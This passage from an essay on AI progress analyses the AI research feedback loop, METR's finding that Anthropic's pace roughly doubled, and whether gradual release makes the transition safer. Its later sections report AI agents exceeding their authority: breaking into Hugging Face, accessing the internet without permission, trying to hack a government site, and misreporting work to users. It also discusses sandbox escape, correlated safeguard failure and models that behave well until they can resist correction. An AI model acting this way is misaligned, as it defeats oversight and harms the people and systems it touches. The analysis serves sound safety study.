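| 3-fold | First stage of training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All of training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All of training | 2.1 |

A rough calculation supports the lower figures. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points whenever computing power or software efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7, and the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year. Together with that growth, a yearly tripling of software efficiency should raise the index by about 17 points a year, and a tenfold increase should raise it by about 25, while the actual gain has been about 15.

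The research groups Epoch AI and Forethought have also studied the history of software progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both found that software progress does not accelerate by itself, without AI joining the research. In 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. Their own model suggests that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

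These findings mean that β is above zero, which makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. Both worked cases had a β of 1, so ideas got harder to find just as quickly in the case that ran away as in the other. Diminishing returns stop the loop only if they outweigh what better AI adds to the research.

That contribution is *s*, the hardest part to measure. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, with r at 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the ECI makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

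They then estimate the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported, in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The strength of the loop would then be about 0.56.

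Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and people's labour is only part of research. If the true gain was twofold, the strength was about 0.28. However, the 15% threshold also depends on r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. They also expect the benefit of each point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So their result is evidence against a runaway loop in mid-2026 but gives little assurance about 2027.

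Naam gives a much lower estimate of the current loop's strength in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*. He calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, with r at 1, that would mean AI had made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how much AI has helped researchers so far, which a laboratory could measure with a randomised trial.

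### Chips and other bottlenecks

The formula treats research as one kind of effort, but AI researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. If a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks and codes infinitely fast would only double the project's pace.

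The reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. Someone with good judgement can skip runs that would have failed, so they would also spend less time waiting. How far research labour can replace computing power is perhaps the biggest open question about the loop. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer it using changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

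A laboratory could find out by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers made hardly any difference, a million AI researchers probably wouldn't make much difference either.

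Many software improvements work only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models than for small ones. If this pattern is inherent to the technology, AI systems that invent better algorithms will soon need bigger computers to benefit from them. But the pattern may instead exist because companies expected their computers to keep growing and so had little reason to look for methods that suit a computer of fixed size.

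AI is also likely to help with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose training a model has two stages that each need one unit of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. If AI makes that stage ten times as efficient, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1, making training as a whole about 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement brings the total to 1.01, a further gain of only 9%. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which the loop may look self-sustaining for a while, then stall unless AI learns to improve the first stage as well.

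Organisations can also gain little from a new technology until they change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of factories that gained little from electricity until their owners rebuilt them. A laboratory that automates coding but still reviews results and sets priorities as before might produce far more code without much more progress. Anthropic reported that its engineers each merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity.

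Money can relieve some of these bottlenecks. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for the chips and data to improve AI further. This loop is slower because someone has to build and power data centres, and people can obstruct it. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from a report on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of the evidence, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and algorithms, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

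METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

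This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Thezvi observes that the public models alone could also be explained by a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up in its Haiku 5.5 system card, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR added newer internal models. Researchers who rely on public scores may therefore notice an acceleration months later than the company could.

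METR also gave reasons why the 1.9 figure could be wrong. Infobae reports that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Comparing later progress with an unusually slow period would make the acceleration look larger.

Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls on Slack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic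 risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

If both numbers are roughly right, people are working 12 times as fast while their company progresses only twice as fast, probably because they are waiting for something, such as experiments, decisions or each other. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

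Outsiders can check very little of this. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His reason is plausible, though withholding the evidence could also benefit a company about to sell shares.

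The report's value therefore depends heavily on METR's judgement and independence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says that METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its work, but that AI companies give it access to their models. Salvaggio says it has close ties to the industry it monitors. METR also disclosed disagreements within its own team, which it would have had reason to leave out if it wanted to please its host or alarm the public.

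### What would a doubled pace mean?

In the model, the pace can double without a runaway loop. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7 times. A loop with a strength of about 0.4 could sustain that. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace gives strengths of 0.2 to 0.6. This fits fairly well with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, which came from quite different data.

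However, a runaway loop would also pass through a doubled pace. In the worked case with λ = 1.2, the growth rate doubles after about 15 months. One measurement is therefore not enough to determine which kind of loop Anthropic has, but several in a row might be. If the pace levels off near twice the old one, the loop is below the threshold. If it reaches three times the old pace and then five, without a matching increase in people and chips, the loop is probably above the threshold.

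The condition about chips matters because AI also costs money to run. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, points out that METR ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training. Companies have also greatly increased the computing power they use to run AI systems that write code, design experiments and produce training data. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth can't continue indefinitely, because a share can't exceed 100%. Some of the acceleration METR attributes to AI may therefore come from a one-off shift of chips into research, and would fade once the shift is complete.

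Forecasters reacted strongly to the report. Thezvi writes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Thezvi also quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who had expected an AI that outperforms people at all AI research around 2030 and now expects it in 2027. Lifland's colleague Kokotajlo had put the chance of benchmark progress accelerating as it did at about 4%. Thezvi put the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

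A forecaster who gave the acceleration a 4% chance should change their mind when it happens, but the size of Lifland's change, about three years, is harder to justify. He and his colleagues drew on many sources of evidence, the biggest of which was METR's report, whose estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3. Small differences in a growth rate produce large differences in dates, so his forecast could move back again if Anthropic's next few models came in lower.

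### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic tracks AI's role in its own research with its R&D Automation Index, which grades that role from none to full autonomy. The share of work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks, but that the chart shows no research task that it completed autonomously.

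Measured as odds, the share rose at least 35-fold in six months, and another rise of that size would take it above 90% by February 2027. Thezvi quotes a less extreme extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. But an extrapolation from two points can easily be wrong, and Anthropic used its own models to grade the work. A newer model might rate the same contribution from Claude more highly, so human graders should regrade a sample of old and new tasks without knowing which is which.

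Automating a large share of tasks can still produce only a small speed-up. If AI took over 26% of equally long tasks and did them instantly, people would still have 74% of the work to do, so progress would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). At 90% automation it would be 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. On this simple view, most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks left to people.

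Naam's figures from OpenAI suggest that many such tasks remain. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time stayed at roughly 15 minutes from January to July 2026. Naam compares this with the four hours that GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark scores would predict, about 16 times as long, but he admits that the comparison is inexact because the tasks differ.

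These results seem to conflict with METR's, perhaps because they measure different things. METR was told that AI mainly speeds up Anthropic's research by assisting people, and an assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save an expert a lot of time. Naam's evidence is therefore a better argument against full automation in the near future than against a doubled pace. He also argued in September that there was no sign yet of accelerating progress, but METR's data on unreleased models now contradicts this, at least for Anthropic.

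Ball sees METR's findings as evidence of weak recursion, in which AI helps people make better AI, and not of strong recursion, in which AI plans and builds its successor by itself. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify those tasks, working from objectives that managers and executives set. McCandlish likewise says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

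Ball's distinction helps us decide who is in control, but not how fast progress can go. In the model, a loop can run away while people still set the goals, if r is high enough and their part of the work doesn't hold up the rest. It might, because a person who has to approve every experiment can approve only so many in a day. A company under pressure from its rivals would be tempted to stop asking for approval.

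### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel thinks that the remaining barriers will fall quickly. Salvaggio quotes his November forecast that AI as good as the best humans at AI research was "a couple of months away". His main argument is a comparison with mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but were solving famous open problems three years later. He argues that AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years in every field where developers can check the answers and let models practise thousands of times. He thinks AI research is such a field, because much of its progress comes from persistence and connecting ideas in neighbouring areas.

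The comparison works well for some of the research. If the goal is to make a program run faster or to reach the same score with less computing power, a computer can measure the result within hours. But the model with the best score may not make a good product or a good researcher. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as when it optimises the code that runs a model, and least where checking takes many, as with a new architecture. Researchers may need a full-scale training run to find out whether an architecture is better, whereas the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on the size of the computer that checks it.

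Salvaggio doubts the comparison for a similar reason. He attributes much of AI's recent progress in code and mathematics to a training method that rewards answers a computer can verify. He thinks this explains models' strong benchmark results, but doubts that the skill extends to choosing what to study. In the study he cites, the people who wrote the original papers graded the agents' attempts. The researchers concluded that agents "can't hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses". Hill-climbing here means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score, so it requires a score. The study covered only two papers, so it is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how common it is.

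However, some evidence suggests that judgement may be another skill that improves with training. Anthropic compared its models with its own researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Models released in 2025 made the better choice 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing the next step in someone else's project is easier than deciding which project to start.

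Patel also estimates that AI systems work about ten times as fast as people and never sleep, so each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week. Progress would speed up by less than that, because experiments would still take time and ideas would still get harder to find. But even if the feedback loop eventually died out, it could produce a remarkable burst of progress.

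If research effort rose 50-fold at once in the slowing case (λ = 0.8 and β = 1) and then stayed there, progress would at first be 50^0.8, or about 23, times as fast. It would slow as improvements got harder to find, and would return to its old pace when software was about 23 times as efficient. Getting there would take five or six months, compared with 18 at a steady doubling every four months, so there would be about a year less warning even without an intelligence explosion. If experiments limited the effective increase in research effort to fivefold, software would be only about 3.6 times as efficient by the time progress returned to its old pace.

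Such a burst might also be confined to certain fields. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration limited to narrow, easily checked abilities is more likely in the near term than general acceleration. Mathematics, software and parts of chemistry could then advance quickly while messier work changed slowly. But they also describe how narrow acceleration might become general. A narrow system working to raise its benchmark scores could discover how to make models that learn continually from experience, the ability Patel and others think AI most lacks in ordinary jobs.

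## Does gradual release make the transition safer?

OpenAI's main practical conclusion from continuity is that the safest route to AGI is to release a series of increasingly capable systems and learn from each. Whether this policy of iterative deployment makes the transition safer depends on how much people can learn from one system about the next. The policy also has to work at the current pace of progress, which METR estimates has roughly doubled at Anthropic since October 2025.

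### From GPT-2 to a series of systems

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but declined to release it in full. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed possible misuses, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI first published a version less than a tenth the size of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. It called this staged release. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019), the gaps between releases gave people time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

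OpenAI did learn from the delay. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gave the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Another partner showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A longer delay would probably have achieved little, because other groups could build the model themselves. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

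Some critics at the time suspected a publicity stunt, and Huang still lists GPT-2 among the industry's false alarms. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, has drawn a milder lesson. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but have little chance of getting the timing right. Staged release suits a forecaster in that position because a false alarm delays the full release by only a few months.

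In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI made gradual release a general policy. It wrote that a gradual transition to AGI would give people time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulations. It hoped that deploying weaker versions first would minimise situations in which the world has only "one shot to get it right".

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, presented this policy as the result of a change of mind. OpenAI said it "used to view the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment" and now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argued that if AGI arrives suddenly, developers can only practise for it by treating today's systems with "outsized caution", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. But if progress is continuous, it said, they make the next system safe by learning from the current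 one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI released GPT-2 incrementally, "with lessons shared at each step", and that none of its caution assumed a sudden AGI. The 2019 announcement largely supports him, since it justified the delay by the risk of spam and fake news. But OpenAI adopted the staged plan only in May, three months after it withheld the model, so its first decision was less incremental than Brundage's summary implies. OpenAI also changed its mind earlier than the 2025 page suggests, since in 2023 it had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence".

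Brundage was mainly worried about how OpenAI would use its new account of GPT-2's history. If the company sees its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, people inside it may dismiss later warnings as alarmist unless they come with overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* noted that the new view also fits the company's commercial strategy.

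### What the argument needs

OpenAI doesn't set out its argument step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. The next system resembles the current one closely enough for the lessons to carry over.
2. Serious failures appear early, while systems are too weak to do irreparable harm.
3. Developers can correct the failures they find.
4. They have time to do so before a much more capable system arrives.

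A smooth capability curve is evidence that successive systems resemble each other. It is weaker evidence that developers can fix a failure, and no evidence that they will have time to fix it, because a smooth curve can still be steep.

The best argument for learning from use comes from other kinds of engineering. In a November 2025 interview, Patel said he couldn't think of another discipline in which people had made a product safer mostly by thinking about it. Aircraft and the Linux operating system became more reliable because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Wide use also exposes rarer failures. If a model does something harmful once in a million tasks, a company that tests it on 10,000 tasks before release has about a 1% chance of seeing the problem. A billion tasks in public use would produce it about 1,000 times.

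### Do the lessons carry over?

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often, with minor changes each time. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always be so similar from one release to the next.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that releasing models step by step was helpful for now, with proper precautions. But he argued that important changes between one model and the next can leave the old precautions ineffective or no longer suited to the threat. He named GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 among the plausible examples so far.

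Precautions can fail in this way even if capability stays on trend. If accuracy per step rose from 0.80 to 0.95, as in the earlier break-in example, a sandbox that takes ten steps to escape would contain the weaker model about nine times out of ten, but its successor less than half the time. Developers who had observed only the weaker model would have good evidence that the sandbox worked, but that evidence would not hold for the successor.

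OpenAI has had a similar experience with chain-of-thought models. On the 2025 page, the company said it would learn how to make these models safe by studying their use in the real world. About 18 months later, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading their reasoning. The company had learned this useful method from one generation of models, but it worked less well on later ones.

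OpenAI had allowed for this possibility, describing insights from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. In a 2023 passage that the MIRI author quotes, it had gone further, saying that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". OpenAI and its critics therefore agree that lessons from earlier models will at some point no longer be enough, but they disagree about whether developers who proceed step by step will recognise that point before they pass it.

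### Finding failures and fixing them

Public use is a good way to find failures caused by accident or carelessness, but a much worse way to find the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear, in which a system behaves well until it can defeat attempts to correct it. Even if such a system behaved well on a billion tasks, its developers would learn almost nothing about what it would do once it reached that point.

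Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that gradual rollouts may also expose people to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. That risk is acceptable when the failure is a rude email, but a company needs to find out in a laboratory, before release, whether a model can help someone design a pathogen.

Whether developers can correct a failure depends partly on how they released the model. thezvi distinguishes closed deployment, in which a company runs the model on its own computers, from open deployment, in which anyone can download the weights. A company can restrict or switch off a closed model but can't recall published weights, so it can responsibly take more risks with a closed model. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it could have stopped at any stage, but it couldn't have undone the earlier ones.

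OpenAI also plans to use several safeguards at once, so that dangerous behaviour would have to get past all of them. If four safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous behaviour and their failures are independent, only one case in 10,000 gets past all four. But thezvi expects the failures to become highly correlated as models grow more capable, because the skills that defeat one safeguard mostly defeat the others. In the extreme case, everything that gets past the first safeguard also gets past the rest, so one case in ten gets past all four. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't show whether their failures are correlated.

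A correction can also create a new problem. When OpenAI withheld a model in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. A model that gives up at every obstacle is safe but not very useful, while one trained to keep trying may treat a security barrier as another obstacle. Developers would have to teach the model to distinguish security barriers from ordinary obstacles, which is harder than making it generally more or less persistent.

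### Is there time?

GPT-2's staged release took nine months, and before OpenAI released the full version, Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. If time horizons double every four months, the best models' horizon would grow almost fivefold during another nine-month release. If the doubling time fell to two months, it would grow about 23-fold.

The MIRI author's main objection is that being able to predict change this fast would not make it manageable. OpenAI wrote that the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's world than today's does from the 1500s, and it expected the transformation to begin within a few years. It gave no date for the transformation's end, so it did not strictly say that centuries of change would fit into a few years. But even if the process took 20 years, each year would bring roughly as much change as 25 years have brought, on average,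 since 1500. Few governments could keep their laws up to date at that rate, even if the change came smoothly.

Releasing a model can also shorten the time people have to prepare for more capable ones. thezvi describes ChatGPT as a starting gun, saying it greatly increased spending on AI and interest in it and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. Its release taught developers and the public a lot about language models, but it also attracted money and rivals, which probably brought more capable models sooner. Judging whether a release made the transition safer requires weighing what people learned from it against how much it sped up the race, and nobody has measured either well.

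The MIRI author also thinks that OpenAI puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. A company that believes its product could cause human extinction should have to show that it won't, and uncertainty is a reason to wait. The author compares OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement about climate change, both of which used open scientific questions to play down a product's harms. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since OpenAI names "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" as a possible outcome on the same page. But OpenAI treats uncertainty mainly as a reason to build and observe. No amount of testing can prove that a very capable system is safe, so a strict burden of proof would rule out building superintelligence for a long time, perhaps indefinitely. The MIRI author would accept that result and wants the companies to stop racing.

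### OpenAI's own conditions

OpenAI has said that it might not release everything. In 2023 it wrote that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, in which case it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". It expected progress to be fast in the final stages, even if the transition began slowly, and thought developers might need to coordinate to slow down at critical points. In 2025 OpenAI added that it might restrict a risky model to trusted users, or release technologies the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

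The companies have since used some of these options, though not always on their own initiative. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before the public launch in July 2026 because the US government had asked for time to assess the model. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had treated GPT-2 in much the same way, but the year before the GPT-5.6 preview it described that decision as a product of an outdated view of AGI.

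These conditions address much of the complaint that OpenAI only wants to keep shipping. But in its 2023 and 2025 statements, OpenAI doesn't specify what evidence would make it change course. Its Preparedness Framework partly fills this gap by defining High and Critical capability levels. However, those levels describe what a model can do, and a company also needs to know when the lessons from earlier releases no longer apply. According to thezvi, iterative deployment is a good policy only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

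### The plan to release nothing first

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 on nearly the opposite plan. The company called itself a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence.

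Sutskever said "Maybe" when Patel asked him in November 2025 whether this was still the plan. In its favor, he said that companies that sell AI have to join a "rat race" and make difficult trade-offs, whereas a laboratory with no products can wait until it is ready. Against it, he said that people need to see powerful AI, because reading an essay about it has nothing like the same effect. Over the previous year he had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and he thought this might change his company's plans.

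Sutskever also said that gradual release would be part of any plan, including a straight shot, and that the only question was what to release first. The two companies' policies are therefore more similar than their slogans suggest. SSI would still have a problem, because its first product would be the one for which people most needed lessons from earlier releases. It can learn something from other companies' releases, but fewer of those lessons will apply if its methods are as different as Sutskever says.

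His picture of superintelligence is another reason for gradual release. He imagines a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by trial and error after deployment. A laboratory couldn't finish its safety work before release, because after six months as a doctor or a programmer, the system would have abilities that nobody had tested.

SSI has stayed close to its original plan. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reported in July that the company, valued at about $32 billion, had shown no product and given no public demonstration in two years. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that one investor expected a first model within days and that others were thought to be pressing for progress. That report is thin, but it points to a weakness in the straight shot, which frees a company from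 having to please customers but still leaves it dependent on investors to pay for its chips.

Sutskever predicted that once AI began to feel powerful, companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety and fierce competitors would start to work together on it. His prediction partly came true in 2026. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress, and Altman agreed. This supports the case for showing people powerful AI, although these statements also followed several incidents that no company had intended to make public.

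### Did the companies learn in 2026?

OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September it partially suspended training of its most advanced systems after an agent accessed the internet without authorisation on the 20th, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. On 28 September, three days after announcing the suspension, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to its best model. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

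One can read these events as warnings that OpenAI heeded. The July incident showed that its agents would exceed their authority to complete a task. Two months later, the company tested a new model for this fault, found it, and did not release the model to the public, even though it was losing ground to Anthropic, which had overtaken it in revenue in the second quarter. This is roughly how iterative deployment is supposed to work. A failure appeared in a system that people could still shut down, and what the company learned affected its next decision.

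The other reading is that OpenAI was releasing new systems before it had learned how to fix the problems it found in earlier ones. The September agent exceeded its authority after OpenAI had had two months to respond to the July attack. OpenAI also acknowledged in September that systems under test had browsed US government websites without authorisation and tried to hack one of them. GPT-6.1 Astra was newer than the models involved in July, and it still didn't reliably stay within its scope. If the lessons from July had carried over well, this fault should have become rarer or milder.

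The number of incidents cannot show which reading is right. Suppose agents exceed their authority once in every 10,000 tasks and a company gives them a million tasks, causing 100 incidents. If the company then halves the rate but runs ten times as many tasks, the public would face 500 incidents, even though the agents misbehave half as often. Better monitoring would raise the count further. OpenAI could help settle the question by giving each generation of models the same tasks, under the same monitoring, and publishing how often they exceeded their instructions and how serious the results were.

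The day after it shelved the model, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper and less powerful one, and introduced agents called Dots. CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the agents are "always-on" and work on a user's continuing tasks without waiting for instructions. These decisions may be consistent, because a weaker model may do less damage and stay within its limits more reliably. But an agent that runs all day has more chances to exceed its authority than one that answers a single request. Altman said that OpenAI was investing more in monitoring its agents, which was sensible but also suggests that the company was still improving its monitoring as it deployed more of them.

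The shelved release is good evidence that OpenAI's checks can stop a product. The September incident is better evidence of whether OpenAI learns from its failures, because it tested whether the company had applied the lessons of July to newer systems, and at least one agent still got through to the internet. However, both the July attack and the September incident came out of internal work, so public release did not reveal the problem and withholding a product could not have prevented it. Iterative deployment lets society get used to AI and shows developers how people misuse it, but it offers much less protection against a model that can cause harm while its developers are still training or testing it.

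Other people can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for being slow to report a June intrusion into a public health portal, according to Gulf News. A delay of a few weeks might hardly matter in an industry that improves its products every few years, but AI companies may have a more capable model by the time the report arrives.

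### Is the explosion the right thing to worry about?

The economist Noah Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion that AI safety debates focus too much on whether there will be an intelligence explosion. If one is possible, he says, slowing down would only delay it. Halving the rate of progress might move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could enforce one. He also doubts alignment research could keep up once the explosion began.

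Smith's argument assumes that an explosion starts at a fixed level of capability, which every developer must eventually reach. In the economists' model of the feedback loop, the start also depends on how much of the research companies hand over to AI. A rule that required people to approve experiments could keep the loop too weak to cause an explosion, while AI still sped up progress. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, but it is an option between a short delay and a complete halt. A delay could also help more than Smith allows. If capability progress slowed by half and safety research didn't slow, researchers would have twice as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrived.

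Smith's other argument is stronger. He points out that people don't count AI's three-year rise in mathematics as an intelligence explosion. He expects that if AI keeps improving at its current steady rate, it will surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He doesn't think it's obvious that an explosion would be more dangerous than this steady progress, or that people could tell the two apart.

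Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would produce smooth economic growth. Firms usually adopt a technology when it becomes worth the cost. Its contribution to productivity in that part of the economy then grows very quickly and is soon complete. Smith cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines, and calls the results "a whole bunch of little local Singularities". If he is right, a company could release models in small, regular steps and still cause a series of sudden changes.

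Any of the four premises behind gradual release could fail without an intelligence explosion. With each new model, a company could publish how long it took to find and fix the last serious failure, and how long it expects to wait before releasing the next model. If finding and fixing a failure takes longer than the wait, the company will release a more capable model with the old fault still in it, even if progress hasn't accelerated.
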